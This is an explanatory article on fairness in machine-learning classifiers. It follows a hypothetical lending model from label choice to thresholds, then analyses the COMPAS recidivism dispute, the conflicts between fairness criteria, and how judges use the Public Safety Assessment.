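# Fairness and safety in decisions made with supervised machine learning

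## How a trained classifier comes to make decisions

Supervised machine learning builds a prediction rule from past cases. People collect many cases with recorded outcomes, and a computer searches for patterns that connect the details of each case with its outcome. The resulting model predicts unknown outcomes in new cases. When the prediction is a category, such as "will repay" or "will default", the model is a classifier. Banks, courts, hospitals, employers and welfare offices use classifiers to help decide whom to lend to, detain, treat, interview or investigate. Self-driving cars use them to classify the objects ahead as pedestrians, vehicles or other things.

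The debate over whether such rules are fair predates the technology. Researchers were debating numerical tests of fairness in the 1960s and 1970s, around the passage of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. By the end of the 1970s they had largely dropped the subject because they had several competing definitions and no clear way to choose between them. Interest has risen sharply since 2016. Much of the new work concerns the statistics of the finished model, but a good deal of the harm arises before the model is finished or once it is in use. Following one classifier from start to finish is the easiest way to see where.

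### Choosing what to predict

An imaginary lender wants software to decide on applications for personal loans. It wants to know whether each applicant can afford the loan, which is called the target. The lender's files don't record this, so it has to choose a label, meaning a recorded outcome that a model can learn to predict. It chooses whether past borrowers fell ninety days behind within two years, which is what "default" means from here on.

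The label is a rough proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for another. For example, a borrower who skipped meals to keep up the payments is recorded as a success. Worse, the gap between label and target can differ between groups, which is called label bias. Suppose customers who live near a branch can persuade a clerk in person to give them an extra month to pay. They have the same financial trouble as other customers, but the records make them look like better risks.

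Barocas and Selbst (2015), in *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas*, raised the same problem with the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission. An employer who wants software to find "good" employees must first define "good" in measurable terms, and reasonable people will disagree about the definition. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, gives the example of an employer who picks "rarely late" as the label. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, they will be late more often, and the label will count against them even where they do the job better.

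Sometimes the label matches the decision maker's goal, but the goal itself is bad. A lender might want customers who pay late fees for years without defaulting, and a model could be very good at finding them. A better label can fix a mismatch with the goal, but it can't fix a bad goal. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2023) warn against confusing the two problems in *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of *Fairness and Machine Learning*.

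### Collecting the past cases

The lender now takes 50,000 old loans from its files, each with the borrower's income, debts, occupation, postcode and length of credit history, plus the label. Only 300 of those loans went to people under 25. The signs of a reliable borrower may be different at 22 than at 50, and 300 cases may be too few for the model to learn the difference. If so, it will judge young applicants mostly by patterns found in older borrowers.

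The files can also reflect past prejudice. Suppose the lender had used its loan officers' risk ratings as the label, and the officers had unfairly marked down applicants from one ethnic group. The model would reproduce that bias, because the ratings are the only standard for a correct answer during training.

Collecting more data can fix a shortage of examples, but it can't fix labels that are consistently wrong in the same direction. Suresh and Guttag (2019) illustrate this in *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* with two hypothetical engineers. One has a smile detector that misses women's smiles too often. She collects more pictures of women, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a model that rates job candidates, trained on human assessors' scores, and it rarely rates women as suitable. He also collects many more examples of women, but the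 model doesn't improve, because the new examples have the same skewed scores.

Lenders have a further gap in their records, which researchers call selective labels: they learn who repays only among the people they lent to.

### Fitting the model

Fitting means adjusting a formula until its output matches the labels in the past cases as closely as possible. *Big Data and Discrimination* (Gillis and Spiess, 2019) describes a lending algorithm that uses data on past borrowers and their defaults to produce a function that turns a consumer's characteristics into a probability of default. The lender leaves some of the past cases out of the fitting and uses them to test the formula.

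The classifier outputs a score between 0 and 1 for each new applicant. If the scores are accurate, about 23 in every 100 people who score 0.23 will default, but the score doesn't show whether a particular applicant will be one of them.

Before fitting, the lender deletes ethnicity, sex and age from the data. This does little to make the model fair, though many people expect it to. *Classification*, another chapter of the same textbook, explains why using the example of pinterest.com. When the chapter was written, visiting the site was slightly correlated with being female. One such clue is nearly useless for guessing someone's sex, but a browsing history contains many, and together they allow a fairly accurate guess. If sex helps to predict the label, the fitting process will tend to reconstruct it from the remaining data.

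Credit data contains many such proxies. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, lists postcodes, surnames and occupations, and gives length of credit history as a possible proxy for age, since a 22-year-old can't have a thirty-year record. A proxy can be a single column or a combination of columns that look harmless individually. Sharma, who works at the lending company Upstart, also shows that one plausible test for proxies would protect the smallest groups least. The test counts a column as a proxy if some value in it makes membership of a group 95% certain. To meet that threshold, the value has to be 19 times as common inside the group as outside it if the group makes up half of all applicants, but about 614 times as common if the group makes up 3%. Sharma proposes holding this ratio constant across groups instead.

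If the lender deletes the proxies as well, it loses whatever legitimate information they gave about repayment, and the gap may not narrow. Gillis and Spiess found in a simulation, using data from Boston mortgage applicants and simulated default rates, that restricting the inputs can have little effect on price differences between groups and can even increase them.

### Setting the threshold

To turn scores into decisions, the lender sets a threshold, a score above which the system refuses the applicant. It chooses 0.30 based on its accounts, which show that it loses $7,000 on a loan that goes bad and earns $3,000 on one that is repaid. At a 30% chance of default, the expected loss (0.30 × $7,000) and the expected gain (0.70 × $3,000) are both $2,100, so the lender expects to lose money on any loan with a higher chance of default.

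To find out how well this works, the lender gives loans to 1,000 applicants in a row, whatever their scores, and waits two years. Few real lenders would do this.

| | Defaulted | Repaid | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score above 0.30 (system would refuse) | 140 | 120 | 260 |
| Score of 0.30 or below (system would approve) | 60 | 680 | 740 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four figures come out of this table.

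- The base rate is the share of people who have the outcome: 200 of 1,000, or 20%.
- The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system flags. Here, 120 of the 800 who repaid, or 15%.
- The false negative rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system misses: 60 of the 200 who defaulted, or 30%.
- The positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the outcome: 140 of 260, or 54%.

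The lender would refuse 120 people who would have paid. They make up 15% of all good customers, which is the false positive rate, and 46% of the people refused, which is one minus the positive predictive value. Both percentages are accurate, but they leave very different impressions, so the lender might advertise the first and a refused applicant might reply with the second.

"Positive" here means a predicted default, which is bad for the applicant. In hiring, a positive is usually the good result, so a false negative is a capable person who doesn't get the job. *Classification* calls this reversal a frequent source of confusion, and it's worth checking what "positive" means in each system before comparing them.

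Now move the threshold. The scores stay the same, and so does the base rate.

| Threshold | Defaulters refused | Good payers refused | False positive rate | False negative rate | Positive predictive value | Accuracy | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 180 | 320 | 40% | 10% | 36% | 66% | $1.30m |
| 0.30 | 140 | 120 | 15% | 30% | 54% | 82% | $1.62m |
| 0.50 | 80 | 30 | 4% | 60% | 73% | 85% | $1.47m |
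| Approve everyone | 0 | 0 | 0% | 100% | none | 80% | $1.00m |

With a fixed set of scores, the lender can reject fewer people who would repay only by approving more who would default, and vice versa. With a low threshold, it rejects nearly all the defaulters but also 320 people who would have repaid. If it raises the threshold enough to approve almost everyone who would repay, it also approves most of the defaulters.

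Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is a poor guide here. Approving everyone is right 80% of the time, almost as often as the lender's system, without predicting anything. In this table, accuracy is highest at a threshold of 0.50, where the lender makes $150,000 less than at 0.30, because accuracy counts a bad loan and a lost customer as one mistake each. *Classification* explains that a threshold of one half gives the fewest errors and is the right choice only if both kinds of error cost the same.

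The profit column includes the $3,000 that a wrong refusal costs the lender, but not the harm to the person who needed the money to fix a car and get to work. It also combines all applicants, so it doesn't show differences between groups. The false positive rate, for example, could be 10% in one group and 25% in another. Fairness criteria disagree about which measures should match across groups.

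### Acting on the result

Once the system is in use, a score above 0.30 might trigger an automatic refusal letter or appear on a loan officer's screen as advice. The officer is a weaker safeguard than it may seem, because of what Zuiderveen Borgesius describes as "automation bias", the tendency to believe computers or follow their advice. He adds that officials may do so partly to limit their own responsibility. Suresh and Guttag also warn that people may instead interpret a score in ways its designers never planned for, so tests of the model alone aren't enough to predict how the decisions will turn out.

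Acting on a prediction can also change the outcome it predicts. Suppose the lender starts charging risky applicants more interest instead of refusing them. The higher payments push some of them into default, and the lender's records then appear to confirm the scores. The textbook mathematics of classification assumes that acting on predictions does not affect outcomes.

The lender tested its model on people much like those in its files. If the lender opens in another city, or a recession arrives, the patterns the model learned may no longer hold. This is called distribution shift, and the lender could not detect it from the earlier test results.

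### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes two ways a decision can wrong a group. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected trait such as race or sex, as the lender would if it added 0.05 to every woman's score. Disparate impact occurs when a rule that looks neutral burdens one group more than another. For example, if the lender refuses anyone with less than five years of credit history, it will mainly turn away young people and recent immigrants. Unequal results alone don't make the rule illegal, because the lender may be able to show that it needs the rule to judge who will repay.

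Machine learning blurs the line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Sharma points out that a model's reliance on a close proxy for race can look like disparate treatment even when race is not one of its inputs.

They can also conflict. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audited 79,251 personal loans from a large US online platform whose model used neither race nor gender. If a lender prices risk correctly, loans to different groups should earn roughly the same return. But loans to women returned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, while loans to Black borrowers returned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for White, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. The auditors traced the gaps partly to the model, which overestimated the risk of lending to women and underestimated it for Black borrowers. As a result, women paid too much for their loans and Black borrowers,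 if anything, paid too little. The evidence is limited because the platform guessed race and gender from names and addresses, and because it withheld its own risk score, so the auditors had to build a substitute from the same inputs. They found that adding race and gender to the model corrects the errors, but doing so is disparate treatment.

### Three different questions

Someone whom the lender refuses could object on several grounds, and a good answer to one is no answer to the others.

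One question is how the lender treats people relative to each other, such as whether it approved others with the same prospects or wrongly refuses one group more often than another. The rates in the table were designed for these comparisons, and most research on algorithmic fairness is about them.

Another question is what the lender owes each applicant, regardless of how others fare. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* discusses several possible obligations: a reason for the decision, a chance to correct mistakes in the file, and a step the applicant could actually take to get a different answer next time. A lender that ignores all appeals treats every group the same but still wrongs the applicants.

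A system can also treat groups equally and be unsafe or not work at all. The same chapter imagines a coach who picks a track team by the colour of the runners' shoes. The coach may be consistent and may pick the same share of every group, but this is still a bad way to choose a team. A braking system that fails to recognise pedestrians at the same rate for every race shows no racial disparity, but it can still be dangerous.

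*What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) argues that the relative question has drawn attention away from the others, and that a model's statistics are only loosely connected to what happens to people. The criticism is striking because Narayanan co-wrote the standard textbook on those statistics. The paper seems right that the other questions have been neglected, though it is perhaps too dismissive of the statistics. Narayanan also accepts that companies and governments, under enough public pressure, have usually been willing to fix a problem when it was just a discriminatory algorithm, and that error rates can be a warning of discrimination in the wider system.

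There is no agreed standard for how well a system must work before it is used on people. One common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen borrower who repays. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. According to *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a typical model in real use has an AUC between 0.7 and 0.8. The imaginary lender's scores, grouped into the four bands created by its thresholds, have an AUC of about 0.84. That is better than typical, yet nearly half the people the lender would refuse would have repaid.

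## The COMPAS recidivism score and the conflict between fairness criteria

Courts in the United States use risk scores to help decide who waits for trial in jail. These scores are somewhat weaker than the imaginary lender's. The best known is COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions), made by Northpointe, now called Equivant. It rates a defendant's risk of recidivism, meaning a return to crime, from 1 to 10. In Broward County, Florida, most defendants answer a COMPAS questionnaire when they arrive at the jail, and the software computes a score from their answers. Race is not an input, and the exact formula is a trade secret.

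In May 2016, ProPublica accused the score of bias against Black defendants and set out its evidence in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*. Northpointe replied that the score worked equally well for Black and white defendants. Both sides had data to support their claims. Within a year, several groups of researchers had proved that no imperfect score could have met both sides' standards of fairness, because the rearrest rates of Black and white defendants in Broward County differed.

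### The Broward County figures

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom the county had assessed in 2013 and 2014 through a public records request. It kept the 11,757 scored before trial and searched court and jail records up to April 2016 for new arrests. The reporters calculated the error rates from the 7,214 of these people whom they believed they could follow for two years. A new arrest within that time counted as recidivism, unless it was for something like a traffic ticket or a missed court hearing. The reporters matched records by name and date of birth, and in a check of 400 cases, just under 4% of the matches were wrong.

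COMPAS scores of 1 to 4 are classed as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The reporters set their threshold at 5 because Northpointe's guide describes medium and high scores as the ones that interest supervision agencies. The percentages below are calculated from the reporters' published counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| Base rate (new arrest within two years) | 51% | 39% |
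| Share flagged (score of 5 or more) | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |
| New arrests among people not flagged | 35% | 29% |

The accusation rests on two error rates. COMPAS had flagged 805 of the 1,795 Black defendants who had no new arrest (45%), but only 349 of the 1,488 white defendants who had none (23%). White defendants more often received the opposite error, which benefits the defendant. Nearly half of the white defendants who did have a new arrest had received a low score.

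Raising the threshold above 5, which some critics said was too low, doesn't remove the disparity. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, the false positive rates fell to 16% and 5%, but the ratio between them increased.

The reporters also ran a regression, a statistical method for comparing people who are alike on several recorded traits. Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a medium or high score than white defendants of the same age and sex, with the same number of prior offences and the same later record. This is weaker evidence of bias than the error table in one respect, because the regression used only a handful of facts from public records, and two people who match on those may have given quite different answers to the questionnaire.

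### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe looked at the defendants whom COMPAS had flagged and found that 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants later had a new arrest. These percentages are the positive predictive values in the table. A flag therefore indicated nearly the same likelihood of a new arrest for both races.

Flores and colleagues checked calibration, meaning whether each score goes with the same rate of new arrests in both groups, and concluded that COMPAS was calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, reanalyzed the Broward data and agreed that COMPAS was approximately calibrated by race. She also found that its positive predictive values were close at any threshold of 5 or above, but that its error rates were unequal across the range of thresholds.

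Without calibration, a 7 might mean a 60% risk for one racial group and a 45% risk for another, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to read the same score differently depending on the defendant's race. In Broward County, the scores were miscalibrated by sex. Among people rated high risk, about 61% of the men had a new arrest within two years, but only 48% of the women. A judge who took the rating at face value would have overestimated the women's risk. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, which Broward didn't use.

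### Three families of criteria

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical tests of fairness between groups. In their textbook, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan sort most of them into three families. Here A is a person's group, S is the score, D = 1 means the system flags the person, and Y = 1 means the person has the outcome being predicted. P(D = 1 | A = a) is the share of group a that the system flags.

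**Independence** requires the decision to be unrelated to group membership. For yes-or-no decisions this is demographic parity:

P(D = 1 | A = a) = P(D = 1 | A = b)

COMPAS fails demographic parity, since it flagged 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white ones. But Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, give two reasons not to rely on this test. A bank could pass it by choosing carefully among applicants from one group and carelessly among those from the other, as long as it accepted the same share of each. And a perfect predictor would fail it whenever the groups' base rates differ. A system that correctly predicted every new arrest in Broward would have flagged 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white ones. Chouldechova considers demographic parity better suited to hiring and admissions, and hard to justify for predicting recidivism.

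**Separation** requires the decision to be unrelated to group membership among people with the same outcome:

P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = a) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, A = b), for y = 0 and y = 1

For y = 0, this means equal false positive rates, and for y = 1, equal false negative rates. Hardt and colleagues call the two conditions together equalized odds. Their weaker version, equal opportunity, covers only people with the good outcome. For bail, it would require that defendants who would stay out of trouble have the same chance of a low score, whatever their race. The newsroom's complaint was based on this kind of criterion.

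**Sufficiency** turns the condition around, and requires the outcome to be unrelated to group membership among people with the same score:

P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = a) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, A = b), for every score s

This condition is called calibration, and replacing S = s with D = 1 gives equal positive predictive value, which is Northpointe's test. A score can meet one criterion and fail the other, because "flagged" covers all scores from 5 to 10. White defendants' scores clustered towards the low end while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly, so a larger share of flagged Black defendants had scores of 9 or 10. This may account for much of the gap between the two groups' positive predictive values, 63% and 59%.

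All three families of criteria compare groups. Counterfactual fairness instead concerns whether one person's result would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group. Some critics think statistical criteria of any kind address the wrong question.

### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova relates the base rate, the positive predictive value (PPV), the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR) in one equation, which takes only a few steps to derive.

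Take a group of N people with base rate p. There are pN people who will have a new arrest, and the system flags a share 1 − FNR of them, so the number of correct flags is pN(1 − FNR). For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, simply because PPV is the share of flags that are correct. Multiplying the two gives the number of false positives. The false positive rate is this number divided by the (1 − p)N people who will have no new arrest:

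FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) and false negative rate (FNR) but different prevalence (p), their false positive rates (FPR) can't be the same. In the following example, the system flags 60% of the people in each group who are later arrested, and 60% of the people it flags in each group are later arrested.

| | Base rate 50% | Base rate 30% |
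|---|---|---|
| People | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Will have a new arrest | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| Will have no new arrest | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

With the higher base rate, there are more people to flag correctly, and wrong flags rise in proportion to correct ones. There are also fewer people without the outcome, so a larger share of them are wrongly flagged.

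The same calculation works with the real figures. If COMPAS had had the same positive predictive value and false negative rate for white defendants as for Black ones, the false positive rates would still have been 45% for Black defendants and about 27% for white defendants. If Northpointe had instead given both groups COMPAS's overall error rates, 32% for false positives and 37% for false negatives, a flag would have meant a 67% chance of a new arrest for a Black defendant and a 56% chance for a white one, and the company would have been criticized for poor calibration.

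A score can equalise the false positive rates and keep the predictive values equal only if the false negative rates diverge. In the example above, lowering the first group's false positive rate from 40% to 17% while 60% of its flags stay correct means flagging only 26% of the people in that group who are later arrested, instead of 60%.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for the scores themselves, without using a threshold. They considered three fairness criteria: calibration within each group, the same average score in both groups for people who have the outcome, and the same average score in both groups for people who don't. All three can hold together only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect.

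The proof is short. Treat each score as a probability. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who have the outcome, so the average score in a group equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Then

(1 − p)x + py = p, which rearranges to (1 − p)x = p(1 − y)

The fairness conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If p differs between the groups, the equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Prediction is then perfect, because everyone without the outcome scores 0 and everyone with it scores 1.

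Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can all nearly hold only if the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect, so relaxing the conditions slightly doesn't help much. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores were produced, so it applies to a judge's private estimates as much as to a computer's.

Psychologists who studied employment tests knew most of this forty years earlier. In *Fairness in machine learning*, the philosopher Long (2020) quotes a 1976 paper in which Hunter and Schmidt wrote that two similar definitions of fairness "almost invariably conflict".

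### Equal error rates through separate thresholds

A court could still equalize error rates across racial groups if it were willing to treat defendants with the same score differently depending on their race. Hardt and colleagues worked out how to do this with the least loss of accuracy. Their method changes only how the trained model's scores become decisions, so it works even when the formula is secret, as Northpointe's is.

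A group's ROC curve plots the share of true cases caught against the false positive rate at every threshold. One threshold per group is enough to equalise either of these rates alone. In Broward, white defendants had a false positive rate of 23% at a threshold of 5, while Black defendants had a rate of 45% at 5 and 16% at 8. Matching the white rate would therefore have meant keeping the threshold at 5 for white defendants and setting it between 5 and 8 for Black defendants.

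Equalising both error rates is harder because both groups must reach the same point, and their ROC curves may not cross at a useful one. Randomising some decisions solves this. The system flags everyone above an upper threshold, clears everyone below a lower one, and flags people in between at random with a set probability. Randomising can reach points below a group's own curve, but this means deliberately making worse decisions about the group that the model predicts better. The result can be no better than what the model achieves for the group it predicts worst.

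Hardt and colleagues regard this as an advantage. A lender whose model is poor at judging minority applicants now loses money as a result, so it has a reason to collect better data about them. I expect this incentive to be weaker for a court, which doesn't lose money from its mistakes as a lender does.

The drawback is that the decision now depends explicitly on race. A Black defendant and a white defendant with the same score of 5, and the same estimated risk, would be treated differently, which looks like disparate treatment under US law. The coin flip is also awkward, because a court would have to tell some defendants that they are in jail by chance.

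### Do unequal error rates matter?

The theorems don't show which fairness criterion to drop. Some people think equal error rates are the easy one to give up, because they don't consider unequal rates evidence of unfairness.

Sam Corbett-Davies, Sharad Goel and colleagues attribute the racial gap in COMPAS's false positive rates to differences in how risk is distributed within each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, quote their explanation that Black defendants are more likely to have high scores partly because they are more likely to have prior arrests, which help predict new ones. If a court applies one threshold to everyone, the group with more high-risk members will have a higher false positive rate. Equalizing these rates means releasing some riskier people while detaining some safer ones, which reduces public safety.

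Long gives the example of a caving trip that is dangerous for anyone over six feet tall. The organisers know only the length of each person's stride, which predicts height equally well for men and women, so they exclude everyone with a long stride. Suppose they wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who are short enough to go, and 40 of the 80 men. The false positive rates are 20% for women and 50% for men, yet a man and a woman with the same stride face the same rule and the same chance of a mistake. Equalising the rates would require excluding some women while admitting men who are just as likely to be too tall. Long considers a procedure fair if it gives proper weight to each person's interest in avoiding a wrong decision, which depends on where the threshold is set. Long concludes that false positive rates are the wrong test of whether the use of COMPAS is fair, but doesn't conclude that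 it is fair.

The philosopher Brian Hedden gives a simpler example. Everyone holds a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to one of two rooms. If one room happens to hold more coins that favour heads, a forecaster who simply reads the labels will have unequal error rates across the rooms, yet it's hard to see how the forecaster has wronged anyone.

False positive rates can also easily improve without anyone being better off. Suppose Broward's police arrested another 1,000 Black residents on trivial grounds, all of them got low scores, and none were arrested again. The false positive rate for Black defendants would drop from 45% to 29%, even though the only change was 1,000 arrests that left those people worse off.

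On the other side, Kleinberg and colleagues point out that defendants who will not reoffend have done nothing to deserve a higher score than their counterparts in another group. Chouldechova calculates that if a flag brings a harsher penalty, the average penalty for defendants who do not reoffend differs between groups by the difference in false positive rates times the difference between the penalties. With the Broward rates, if a flag meant 30 more days in jail, Black defendants with no new arrest would spend about six more days there on average than white defendants with no new arrest.

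Long responds by imagining that the court gives money to everyone flagged as high risk. Black defendants with no new arrest would then receive more of it than white defendants with no new arrest. To equalize false positive rates, the court would have to refuse the money to some Black defendants while paying white defendants at the same risk. That seems perverse, but it shows only that equal rates are a bad goal in themselves, not that the six days in jail are harmless.

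The legal scholar Deborah Hellman defends error rates on different grounds. She argues that calibration concerns what a judge should believe about a defendant, while fairness concerns what the judge does. In her view, the ratio of false positives to false negatives can indicate how much the people who set the threshold cared about each kind of error. In Broward, COMPAS made about three false positives for every two false negatives among Black defendants, and about three for every four among white defendants. One could infer that those people worried more about releasing a Black defendant who would reoffend than about jailing one who would not, and had the opposite priority for white defendants. Doubters reply that a single threshold and different base rates will produce the same pattern even if nobody has these priorities. This does not refute Hellman's claim, since she treats the imbalance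 as a reason to look further and not as proof.

Calibration alone is a very weak protection. Suppose Northpointe had ignored its questionnaire and given every Black defendant a risk of 51% and every white defendant a risk of 39%. These scores would be perfectly calibrated, but with a threshold of 50%, a court would jail every Black defendant and release every white one. The false positive rates would reveal the problem, since they would be 100% for Black defendants and 0% for white defendants.

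So the doubters are right that equal error rates make a poor target, but a large gap is still worth investigating, and the investigation has to look beyond the statistics. Hardt and colleagues constructed two cases to prove this. In one, the score takes account of a feature such as the language a person speaks at home, which helps predict repayment only because it reveals their group. In the other, the score uses only income, which directly affects repayment and happens to differ between groups. Most people would judge these cases differently, but the relationship between score, group and outcome is identical in both, so no test based on those three things can tell them apart.

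Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar whom Cofone and Khern-am-nuai quote, argues that anyone troubled by the gap should question the whole practice of restricting people's liberty because of predicted risk, with or without software.

### Arrests are not crimes

The discussion so far has treated a new arrest as a new crime. The target is whether a defendant will offend again or, for many decisions, whether they will commit a violent offence. Nobody has that information, so the label is whether police arrested the defendant again. This label misses undetected crimes and includes arrests of innocent people.

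There is good evidence that the gap between arrests and crimes differs by race, at least for drugs, where surveys give an independent measure of who breaks the law. If the gap were the same for both races, it would only add noise to the results. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite figures showing that Black people make up 12.5% of illegal drug users but 29% of drug arrests. They also cite a review of many studies which found that police are more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones. The evidence on violent crime is more disputed, and there is no comparable survey of offenders to settle the question.

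Differences in policing could account for almost all of the difference in base rates on which the impossibility results depend. In a hypothetical example, if police arrested 80% of Black reoffenders and 60% of white reoffenders, and never arrested anyone innocent, Broward's base rates of 51% and 39% would correspond to true reoffending rates of 64% and 66%.

This would weaken Northpointe's defence most. If 48% of each group with a given score have a new arrest, then on the same assumptions 60% of the Black defendants with that score reoffend, and 80% of the white ones. A score calibrated to arrests would therefore overstate Black defendants' risk relative to white defendants', and checking it against more arrest records would not reveal this.

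The newsroom's figures are also affected, because some of the people it counted as false positives did reoffend and weren't caught. If white offenders are caught less often, the white false positives include more of these people. The true gap could be larger or smaller than 45% against 23%, depending on how the uncaught offenders scored, which nobody knows.

The base rates also reflect a data-processing error. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that the reporters had applied their two-year cut-off to people without a new arrest but not to people with one. This left too many people with new arrests in the data, so 51% and 39% are both too high. The error also inflates the positive predictive values, but it does not affect the false positive rates, which count only people without a new arrest.

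### Does fairness cost accuracy?

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that if the label is distorted, accuracy measured against it is distorted too. This is their answer to critics who say that fairness constraints make predictions less accurate and so put more dangerous people on the street. They reply that the constraints make models worse at predicting arrests, which is different from predicting crimes. If arrests exaggerate the risk from Black defendants, a constraint that lowers their scores may bring the predictions closer to the truth.

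The argument is logically sound, and it usefully shows that a drop in measured accuracy is not a count of extra crimes. The accompanying experiments are much less convincing.

They estimate that being Black raises a defendant's COMPAS score by 12% to 19%, other things being equal. They write that they controlled for criminal history, but the variables they list, which include age, sex, marital status and custody status, do not include a count of earlier arrests or convictions. Some of the effect they attribute to race may therefore be due to prior record.

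They also report that ordinary models amplify bias. In their data, Black defendants were 2.1 times as likely as others to have a high COMPAS score, and a model trained on the data predicted high scores for them at 2.7 times the rate for others. However, this model was trained to predict COMPAS scores. The experiment therefore shows that an imitation of COMPAS exaggerates the differences in COMPAS scores, but it doesn't test whether COMPAS exaggerates the differences in arrests. Some exaggeration is also expected from any classifier with a yes-or-no output. If 60% of people with a certain profile have high scores, the model will tend to put everyone with that profile in the high group.

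A bigger problem with the test of the main claim is that the model constrained to satisfy demographic parity classed about 98% of people as low risk. The paper compares the model's predictions with new arrests for 1,244 people. The model classed 607 of 621 Black defendants and 614 of 623 others as low risk. These rates are nearly equal, but a lender could also achieve parity by approving every applicant. Of the 441 people who had a new arrest, the constrained model flagged 20, while the unconstrained model had flagged 210.

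The model constrained to satisfy equalized odds is far more lenient than the unconstrained model. It flagged about half as many people, 219 instead of 431, which meant 102 fewer people wrongly flagged and 110 more people missed who had a new arrest. Its accuracy in predicting new arrests was therefore almost the same, at 75.9% compared with 76.5%. A court could get a similar trade-off by raising the threshold for everybody. Isolating the effect of the fairness constraint would require comparing models that flag the same number of people.

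Even a better experiment would still be missing data on crimes. A constraint helps only if it shifts decisions in the right direction and by about the right amount, and Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that it could overcorrect or undercorrect. Equal flagging rates would be close to ideal with the invented arrest rates above, but if police arrested reoffenders of both races equally often, the critics would be right about the constraint's drawbacks. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai's main evidence on the size of the distortion is that their 12% to 19% figure is similar to an 11% racial gap that another study found in pretrial detention, which they concede isn't conclusive.

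Developers may be able to reduce disparities without settling which fairness criterion to use. Black and colleagues argue that most prediction problems have several equally accurate models, and that developers should have to look for the ones with smaller disparities. This can narrow a gap caused by a careless choice of model, but it can't remove the conflict between criteria that arises when base rates differ between groups.

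Another approach is to remove inputs that predict policing better than they predict behaviour. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai report an example from Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, a person's neighbourhood. Someone who lives where police patrol heavily is more likely to be arrested again, but may be no more likely to commit a crime. Leaving out the neighbourhood makes the model worse at predicting arrests but can make it better at predicting offences.

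A developer could also choose a label closer to what courts care about, such as arrests for violent crime. These arrests are much rarer, so a model has fewer examples of them to learn from. COMPAS has a separate score for violence, and when ProPublica tested it in Broward County, only 20% of the people it flagged had a new arrest for a violent offence. The violence score's false positive rate was 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants.

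## What judges do with risk scores

A judge who reads a risk score still decides whether to jail the defendant, and can overrule a score that looks wrong or unfair. How well this safeguard works depends on what judges do with the scores. The best evidence concerns the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), because researchers have run randomised trials in which judges received it in some cases and not in others.

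### What the PSA predicts and recommends

Courts use the PSA soon after an arrest, when a judge decides whether to release the defendant before trial and on what conditions. Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, paid for its development, and dozens of US jurisdictions now use it. Unlike COMPAS, it needs no questionnaire, so a clerk can calculate the score from court records.

The risk score has nine inputs. Three are the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, and whether another charge was pending at the time of the arrest. The other six cover the defendant's record: misdemeanour convictions, felony convictions, violent convictions, missed court dates in the last two years, older missed court dates, and any sentence to jail or prison. The score does not use race or sex. According to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in court,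 the weights appear to come from a standard statistical model of past cases, rounded to make the arithmetic easy.

The PSA gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for the risk of missing court and the risk of new criminal activity, and a yes-or-no flag for violence. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *The Public Safety Assessment* (2021) defines new criminal activity as an arrest while on pretrial release, so the label is again an arrest rather than a crime. A missed hearing counts only if the court responds with a warrant or something similar.

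The scoring rules are the same everywhere, but each jurisdiction writes its own Decision Making Framework, which turns the scores into a recommendation that the judge is free to ignore. Two people with identical scores can therefore get different recommendations in different counties.

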